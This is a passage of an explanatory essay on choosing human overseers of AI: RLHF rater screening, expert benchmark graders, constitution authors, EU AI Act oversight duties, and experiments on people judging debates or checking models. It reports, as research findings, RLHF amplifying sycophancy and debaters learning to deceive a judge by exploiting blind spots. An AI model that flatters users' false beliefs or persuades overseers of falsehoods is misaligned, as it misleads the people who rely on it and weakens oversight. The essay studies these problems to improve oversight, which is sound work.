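# Which humans should oversee AI: median people, expert committees, lotteries and coherent extrapolated volition

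## What the human in the loop is asked to do, and why it matters who it is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge, direct or stop what an AI system does. Developers rely on it at nearly every stage. People select the data that a model learns from, compare its answers during training, audit it, and approve or block its actions. When training or an action cannot go ahead without a person's judgement, engineers call that person a "human in the loop", and anyone in that position is an overseer. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, therefore depends on how good these judgements are. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of these judgements. People who propose oversight also tend not to specify who the overseers should be.

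That gap came up in a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum for writing on AI alignment. In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, Cameron Berg (2022) observed that many of the most coherent safety proposals rely on a human decision-maker, and inferred that their proponents must think something about the human mind makes people fit for the job. Berg suggested that this was moral and social cognition, since few of us would let a psychopath decide which of two AI systems had argued honestly. A commenter answered that "human in the loop" partly means "we don't actually know why we trust (some) other humans", and that supporters of such schemes hand the hard part to the people they happen to trust. The commenter argued that supporters should have to say exactly how they will pick these people. The commenter presumed that nobody had in mind a lottery, or a median person with a little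 training, and asked what scale the median would be measured on. Perhaps supporters imagined a small committee of academics, the commenter suggested, or were counting on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Berg agreed that nobody knows why we trust some people, and proposed finding out, then perhaps building the relevant mechanisms into AI directly and doing without the human. That may be worth trying, but it doesn't tell a developer whom to appoint in the meantime. Ruling out psychopaths is sensible, but it doesn't help much either. One participant compared it to not choosing a blind person to watch the road for a self-driving car. Another pointed out that psychopathy is hard to test for and that there are many other reasons to distrust someone, and called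 the choice of specific humans "really hard, and important".

### Four roles

Part of the difficulty is that "the human in the loop" covers several jobs.

A *rater* scores or compares a model's outputs, and the developer uses the results as training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors, who needed no expertise, picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds.

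A *judge* decides which of several answers or arguments is right, often with help from AI. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), one AI system recommends a holiday in Alaska, another recommends Bali, and a person chooses between them based on what the two systems say.

A *run-time overseer* watches a system while it acts and can approve, correct or stop it. A programmer whose coding agent asks permission before it deletes files holds this role. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers under the EU AI Act are expected to monitor for anomalies, interpret and override outputs, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In practice, users click through repeated requests and stop paying attention to what they approve. To approve each step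 properly, they would have to assess it as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's whole plan.

A *principal* is a person whose instructions a developer builds the system to follow. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, extends it to people whom the system affects. In predictive policing, for example, the narrow definition includes the police commander who directs the software but excludes residents of the neighbourhoods it flags, even though they live with the results and have the least opportunity to correct them.

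One person can hold several of these roles at once. The programmer with the coding agent is its principal and run-time overseer, and also becomes a rater if the developer trains on the record of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues trace this combination of roles to three older traditions: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies data.

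### Where the person's judgement enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the judgments of human raters to shape a model's behaviour. The raters first compare pairs of outputs. To predict their choices, the developer then fits a reward model, a second network that assigns a number *r* to any output. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B). Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs with high predicted reward. In the 2017 experiments, raters saw less than one percent of the agent's interactions with its environment and the reward model scored the rest, so a small number of hurried choices shaped much of the training. The standard formula also assumes that all raters share one set of preferences, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that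 they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

Debate is for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems, each trained to win, give their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the systems argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the system arguing for Alaska points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Its opponent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a point that the judge can assess correctly. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which holds only if the judge can recognise a refutation. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The paper's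 theory implies that debate works very well above some threshold of judging ability, but leaves open whether humans reach it. The paper's one measured experiment doesn't answer this, because the judge was an image classifier. The paper suggests remedies such as taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges and giving extra weight to people who test well. Irving and Amanda Askell later called on social scientists to run debate experiments with people.

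In iterated amplification, the human acts as a coordinator. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who breaks a hard question into smaller ones, passes those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to produce such answers by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. Nobody writes down what a good answer is, so the standard exists only in how the person divides the question and combines the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. The finished model approximates a very large team of copies of that one person. The 2018 experiments did not test whether real people can do this well, because a hand-written algorithm took the human's place.

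### Accuracy, values and the right to decide

Choosing an overseer for any of these positions means answering who judges facts accurately, whose values should count, and who has the right to decide. These questions are easy to confuse. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates them for raters by asking why a developer should defer to a rater. The rater may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case they can overrule the rater whenever they like. The rater may be supplying evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or the rater may have some authority, so that the choice binds the developer because of who made it, whether or not it is correct.

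These reasons call for different people. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, so the developer should look for raters with medical knowledge. Whether repeating a slur from a song lyric is offensive depends on the community, so the raters should resemble that community or be unusually good at judging what it finds offensive. Coyne's third case is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but Coyne argues that whether the model should engage with the dispute is a question of democratic legitimacy and calls for public input.

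A hospital pharmacist is an excellent choice for checking doses. But she may be a poor guide to what teenagers, or her own neighbours, find offensive, and her training gives her no more right than anyone else to settle how a model with many millions of users handles a disputed election. A bus driver drawn by lot would be useless for checking doses but a perfectly good member of a panel that represents the public. On Coyne's account, however, a lone rater has no authority just from being a rater. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company agrees to defer to them.

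Expertise in ethics wouldn't be enough either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even if we were very confident in a single moral theory, other people would still disagree with it, and we would need principles they could accept. LaCroix similarly argues that a system can perform almost perfectly, in full view of the people running it, and still serve one group at the expense of another.

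Confusing the questions has practical consequences. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues may well improve a pool that checks facts, since agreement about facts suggests that the raters are accurate. In a pool meant to represent the public, doing so removes the disagreement the developer set out to measure. The questions can overlap, though. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because a lottery picked the jurors. There is also a case for giving raters no independent weight at all, since the company then remains plainly responsible for what its model does.

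### Random and systematic error

On questions of fact, a developer can make up for choosing raters less carefully by hiring more of them if their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the errors are systematic, meaning that most raters lean toward the same wrong answer, adding raters makes the result worse. Suppose a question has a correct answer, worded cautiously, and a wrong one, worded confidently. If each rater independently picks the correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If most raters find confidence persuasive, so that each picks the correct answer with probability only 0.4, a majority of three is right about 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 percent.

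The raters' bias carries over into the learned reward. If 60 percent of comparisons favour the confident wrong answer, the formula above gives that answer a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the alternative's. Collecting more comparisons measures this bias more precisely but doesn't reduce it. The margin of error on the 60 percent falls from about ten percentage points with a hundred comparisons to about one with ten thousand.

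Training then enlarges the raters' bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the model seeks reward while a penalty holds it near its starting behaviour. When only two answers are possible, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by e^(βd), where d is its lead in reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. If raters prefer the wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the model starts out giving each answer equally often, the trained model gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 10. The paper applies this to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. It treats the raters' preferences as those of a whole population, so the effect does not come from a shortage of data. Such leads in reward were also common in their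 experiments.

In their early work on RLHF in 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Such random errors turn a 60 percent preference into 59 percent and can never reverse it. But psychologists have long known that people also make systematic errors, such as anchoring on a number they saw earlier. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that these errors contaminate the feedback used to train production AI systems.

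Raters do prefer confidence, roughly as in the example, but the preference takes the form of a dislike of hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched datasets of human comparisons and found that raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones, but showed no liking for emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure". A reward model trained on those datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. In a separate trivia experiment with small groups of US participants, people relied on confident wrong answers 73 percent of the time. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models also favour responses with a high confidence score attached, even when the researchers assigned the score at random.

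Some apparent carelessness among raters also skews their judgments in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters who judge harm inconsistently also tend to judge it leniently, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, so the choice of raters changes what the model learns to treat as harmful. The study found no demographic group or other simple trait that developers could use to screen out inconsistent raters. It is still unknown whether removing them yields a better reward model.

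AI assistance can bias raters in the same direction. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three unaided raters were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for an AI model, and they were right on 36.7 percent of the items that the model got wrong. When an AI assistant offered raters three candidate answers, overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 percent, but accuracy on the items that the model got wrong fell to 20.6 percent. The comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the drop. If it did, a developer who hires more raters and gives them all the same assistant gets fewer independent opinions than the number of raters suggests.

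## How raters and overseers are chosen today

### The screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and published its hiring procedure for raters in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Because some user requests touched on sensitive subjects, the researchers wanted raters who would notice harmful text and who knew what different groups find offensive.

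Candidates took four tests. They flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. They ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often the rankings matched theirs. They also wrote their own answers to a small set of delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Lastly, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

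The researchers looked for 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, 53 percent of the raters were based in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States. It also reports that three quarters were under 35 and 90 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree. Only 19 raters answered the voluntary questionnaire behind these figures, so each rater accounts for about five percentage points.

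The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, and they agreed slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time, perhaps because people who are alert to sensitive content find more to disagree about. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so for roughly a quarter of comparisons, a different rater might well have trained the model toward the opposite preference.

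### What agreement with staff passes on

Testing whether workers agree with the researchers is partly a way to test whether they are careful. An earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), had no such test. The researchers sent Scale AI's workers instructions and about 100 worked examples, and the workers chose the best of four texts. Their choices matched the researchers' only 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. With agreement that low, it is hard to tell a careless worker from one who understood the task differently.

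But the test also measures whether a candidate shares the researchers' values, and the score doesn't separate this from carefulness. Suppose a fifth of the items depend on a value that one candidate doesn't share with the researchers. She disagrees with them on all of those items and matches them on 90 percent of the rest, so she scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, just under the cutoff. Another candidate shares the researchers' values but makes mistakes on one item in five. He scores 80 percent and passes, although she is more careful.

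Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Their preferences also influenced the model through the written instructions and a chat room where they answered raters' questions about difficult cases. For example, InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a plain answer, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Zhou and colleagues found that raters left to themselves tend to mark hedged answers down, so the instructions may have outweighed the raters' own inclination.

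The unscreened group offers some evidence that the screening mattered little, since its members also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6 percent accuracy, so they had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. Neither result is much evidence about contested questions, though. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, which raters could see whatever their values. Only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgement, so a group with quite different values could agree with the screened raters on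 nearly everything else.

At about the same time, Anthropic did the opposite. Coyne recounts that its 2022 work on human feedback let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The company picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. This approach leaves more room for the workers' own views, but someone who writes lively dialogues isn't necessarily a good judge of harm. Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which Coyne thinks reduced their independence, though perhaps unavoidably.

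Coyne's wider worry is that a company can tell the public it relied on expert or representative raters while selecting them for agreeing with its staff and correcting them when they don't. If the model then causes harm, some of the blame seems to fall on the raters, although the company made the decisions. Vague instructions are a separate problem, because a rater told only to check that an answer is "harmless" can't know whether to apply company policy, her own conscience or her neighbours' standards, and different raters will guess differently.

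Some projects still choose raters by how well they agree with experts. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the project team had 70 outside applicants rate sample answers for correctness, safety, fairness and language. It then chose people by how well their ratings matched "gold-standard" evaluations, how clearly they justified them, and how well they knew the subject. Only those whose agreement with expert labels met the project's threshold went on to live work. Employees and trained specialists from the project made up about 40 percent of the final team.

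### Hiring professionals

OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT raters to skip any comparison that required expertise they lacked. This works while such comparisons are rare, but developers now want models to do the work of physicians, lawyers and programmers, and they pay people from these professions to write and grade the tests. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI hired raters for GPT-4 and later work. Public accounts of hiring are fuller for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

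Experts on these projects often write rubrics. For each question, a specialist lists what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid. A grader, which may be another AI model, can then check any number of answers against the list without further judgement from the specialist. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is a large example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate criteria.

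Recruiters look first at a person's record. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law and software development, required at least four years in the occupation and a history of promotion, recognition and management. The average expert had 14 years of experience. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. *ProfBench* (2025) had stricter requirements for where people had worked or studied. Consultants generally needed two years at one of seven named firms, such as McKinsey or Deloitte, or four years elsewhere. Finance experts needed two years at a selective bank, and scientists needed a doctorate in physics or chemistry from one of the world's top 100 universities.

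Chinese projects recruit in much the same way. *Xpertbench* (2026) found its experts through open registration, referrals from colleagues and outside vendors. All had at least three years of practical experience, and together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. The organisers dropped anyone whose work was weak or inconsistent.

Sometimes the developer leaves much of the choice to another company. The 49 experts who helped write rubrics for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) came from annotation vendors, which tested their skills, reviewed their previous employers and seniority, and checked that they could write clearly. Either a recruiter or an AI system interviewed them, so in some cases AI helped decide which people would set the standard for other AI.

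A good employer or degree is evidence that someone knows the field, which is what a developer needs for checking facts. It is weaker evidence that the person can judge a model's answer, which is a different task from writing one. Choosing people by these credentials can also narrow the pool for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Of the 38 annotators on *ProfBench*, 20 were in the United States and only four, all in India, were outside North America, Europe and Australia. An annotator's location hardly matters for a question about chemical bonds, but it could affect what they consider sound advice to a company.

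"Physician" is a broad category too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, set its pass mark using 135 physicians, 80 of whom were residents still in training. One group answered 285 of the benchmark's cases, and an independent group marked the answers against the same rubrics used for the models. The physicians' answers met only 34 percent of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30 per case. A rubric can list everything worth mentioning, while a working doctor mentions what seems necessary, so the low score doesn't show that the physicians were bad at medicine. It does show that experts can fall short of a standard written by experts, and *ClinConsensus* accordingly set its main threshold at ten criteria.

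### Checking the professionals

A staff researcher usually can't tell whether a specialist is right, so the obvious check is another specialist. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a project that split the work among fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Two defined the tasks and marking rules, seven wrote the criteria, three audited the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. Every medical claim in the criteria had to cite a traceable source. Everyone who wrote, reviewed or settled criteria declared any interest in the models under test, in related products or in the bodies that issue clinical guidelines. Physicians with a direct conflict over a criterion took no part in the final ruling on it. For OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional, at least three physicians ruled on each example over three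 rounds of review, according to a summary by OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

Review by colleagues works best when they would agree after looking at the evidence, but physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Most answers had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. That is only moderately better than chance. Physicians passed answers 77 percent of the time, and two graders passing answers at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

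Disagreement was highest, at 30 percent, on whether a model had sought enough context, and was about 26 percent on emergency referrals. Some of this is probably medical uncertainty. But a physician deciding when a chatbot should send someone to hospital also has to weigh needless trips against missed emergencies. Medical training doesn't settle how cautious to be, so a developer who hires physicians to check facts usually gets their views on caution as well.

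### Writing the principles

Developers can also replace human raters with an AI model. In constitutional AI, people write down principles, and a language model uses them to rate other outputs. This costs much less than human feedback and is easier to expand. Coyne points out that it also shifts influence from the raters to the people who write the principles, so they become the people to examine. An instruction to human raters such as "avoid harm" is so vague that it conveys hardly any of the designers' preferences, and the raters supply the rest. Written principles are more specific and convey more of their writers' preferences, and the model fills the remaining gaps from the human text it was trained on.

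Anthropic names the people who wrote its constitution, the document that describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, safety and concentrations of power, and was mainly responsible for revising the autumn 2025 draft. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. Jared Kaplan helped set the document's direction, Holden Karnofsky gave feedback throughout, and the acknowledgements list dozens of other employees who commented.

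The company also names 17 outsiders who gave detailed comments, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. Anthropic doesn't explain there how it picked them. They are learned and somewhat varied in outlook, but they only advised Anthropic, which made the decisions itself. Those decisions matter a good deal because the company gives the constitution precedence over any conflicting instruction or guideline.

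Several Claude models also gave feedback on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text. Anthropic calls them valuable contributors. However, they are not independent in the way an outside philosopher is, because Anthropic had already trained them towards a character it chose. A model may approve of a passage because the passage is good or because its training disposed it to approve.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has many more authors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment or propose changes and that dozens have contributed text. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications teams all give input. "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", whom the company doesn't name, gives final approval. OpenAI says it involves so many people because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour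 and its consequences in mind. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company also surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the text where they disagreed with it.

Involving many employees is a good way to find mistakes and contradictions, but it is less useful for finding assumptions that the whole staff shares. OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely, though the people reaching it have all chosen to work for the same employer. Outsiders can trace Anthropic's decisions to particular people more easily than OpenAI's. Critics of Claude's constitution know who wrote most of it and can look up what those people have argued elsewhere. Outsiders can read every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec and send in objections, but they have no comparable list of authors.

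### What European law requires

Laws on human oversight mostly concern people who supervise a finished system. The best-known requirements are in two articles of the European Union's AI Act that cover "high-risk" systems. Such systems include software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and safety components of regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. If a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule doesn't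 apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 obliges deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants therefore can't meet its duty by naming a junior assistant who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking. Requiring authority is useful because a knowledgeable overseer can't prevent much if nobody has to obey them.

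The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. High-risk systems of the kind used in hiring or lending were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in mid-June that Parliament had approved the changes, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of the month. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Some other parts of the Act are already in force, including its bans on certain practices and most of its transparency rules. Other laws may also require an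 organisation to supervise its software in the meantime.

The delay did not change the content of the oversight duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mostly gained time, and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. However, the Act sets rather few checkable requirements for choosing overseers. It sets no qualification, minimum training or test, and it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise in an hour. Nor do the Act's two articles require overseers to declare conflicts of interest, as the fourteen clinicians did for a benchmark. A deployer may appoint a manager whose bonus depends on how many applications the software processes, provided that she is competent, trained and able to overrule it.

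Part of this vagueness is deliberate. Supervising an exam-marking system requires different competence from supervising a border check, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the detail of the high-risk rules, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the high-risk rules, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

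The two articles also don't cover most of the people described above. They require competence, training and authority only of people who oversee a system in use, which excludes contractors who compare answers during a model's training, physicians who write rubrics and people who write a model's constitution. From December 2027, the requirement will apply to someone who checks one company's ranking of job applicants, but not to someone whose ratings shape a model that thousands of companies use.

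## Testing how well a person judges

European law requires overseers to be competent but doesn't say how to test this. The idea of systematically testing the people who judge AI debates goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). AI systems couldn't yet argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge.

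### The threshold argument

Debate can lead a judge to a better answer than she would reach alone, because following an argument is easier than coming up with it. Suppose a judge is convinced that branded painkillers work better than generic ones. If she changes her mind when shown that the active ingredient is identical, the honest debater can win by pointing this out, and training rewards honesty. If she dismisses the evidence, the dishonest debater wins by telling her what she already believes, and training teaches the debaters to find more false claims she will accept, which adds to her errors.

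Irving and Askell therefore suspected, in line with the original proposal for debate, that debate fails when judges fall below some threshold of ability, but they called this "only intuition". The range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many.

If there is a sharp threshold, choosing a slightly worse judge could turn training that rewards honesty into training that rewards deception. Small differences in ability matter less in most other jobs, such as proofreading, where a slightly worse worker misses a few more typos. The ability a judge needs may also rise over time, so someone who judges today's systems well may not be good enough for their successors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a comparison of four oversight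 games in which debate did best, but the overseer's success rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

A better format might let less capable people judge well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate needs a very capable judge, and that weaker judges do better when the AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. Format also mattered when Irving and Askell staged an informal debate about theoretical computer science. A layperson who was present throughout believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about what the question meant, which the honest debater never noticed or corrected. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in their next debate by letting the judge ask questions.

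### Superjudges

Irving and Askell wanted to know how well a person picked at random would judge without training, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill in one field carries over to others, and whether training improves judgment. An average score against ordinary arguments only partly answers even the first question because, although the developer may pick the judge at random, the debaters then train against that judge and learn whatever persuades that person.

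Irving and Askell based their hopes on an analogy with forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found amateurs who predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, whereas lucky guessers would have drifted back towards the average. They also seemed less prone to cognitive biases, improved with careful practice, and did better still in teams. Forecasters in general were still more accurate one to two years after brief training in probability. Irving and Askell thought a similar programme might find, train or assemble "superjudges", who would judge debates well enough for developers to be confident that debate rewards honesty.

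The analogy between forecasting and judging has two weaknesses. Tetlock could identify good forecasters because people eventually learn whether a predicted event happened, but a judge may rule on a question that nobody can ever check. A trained debater also adapts to a judge's blind spots, while world events don't adapt to a forecaster's.

The forecasting results suggest that a developer shouldn't simply hire experts. Irving and Askell note that expertise can reduce bias, but that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts. They distinguish knowing a subject from being able to evaluate an argument about it. Knowing surgery helps little in a dispute about contract law, but the habit of asking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence might help in both fields.

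### Checking a model that is usually right

In practice, many overseers already know the AI system's answer and that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position with questions on medicine or surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the correct one 75 percent of the time. The researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time.

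In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, one on each of four subjects. For each, they gave an answer, questioned an OpenAI chat model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, because considering the alternative is a known remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy.

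Participants were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to the model, but they would have done better by always copying the model's answer. Those who saw both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference too small to show that the arguments helped overall. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference.

The participants did sometimes spot the model's errors. Each of them faced one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. In 20 of those cases the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, while in 40 the participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. But they also rejected correct answers. The overall score implies that they were right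 on about 82 percent of the questions that the model got right. Compared with copying the model's answers, they gained about 9 percentage points by correcting its mistakes and lost about 13 by overruling it when it was right.

Seeing both arguments helped on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. This result is more encouraging than the overall score because an overseer's main job is to catch such errors. However, anyone who relies on finding contradictions would miss the errors of a model that stays consistent.

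For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task reliably. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They earned $17.50 a question, and 39 of them could earn a further $15 for each correct answer.

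The group with the list got 73 percent right and the group without it 74 percent. Subject experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so the list may mostly have been a distraction. More worrying, research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have become surer whenever they confirmed part of its reasoning, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

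Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches and also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two got 50 and 58 percent. If everyone had been equally able and every question equally hard, luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.73 × 0.27 / 48). The actual standard deviation was 12 points in the unassisted group and 4 and 6 points in the two assisted groups.

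These were only ten people, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, but the pattern makes sense. People who mostly accept the same model's answers get about the same score, so a developer who tests candidates this way may conclude that they are equally good when some would judge far better without the model. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of the top two performers' research to try to pass on their skill, but this did no better than asking the model directly.

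These results conflict with a more hopeful experiment that Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022. People talking to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for factual exam questions, they found that participants sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

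Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a nurse and a model each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the model doesn't know 20 of the nurse's 60. Together they can answer 80, even if the nurse never detects a flaw in the model's reasoning. Once the model has learned those 20 answers, the nurse no longer improves the result.

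The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning helped. Conversation length also made no difference on the same study's reading-comprehension questions, where people working with the model again did better than either alone. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version published by AAAI, adds that its disappointing results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly.

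### People judging AI debates

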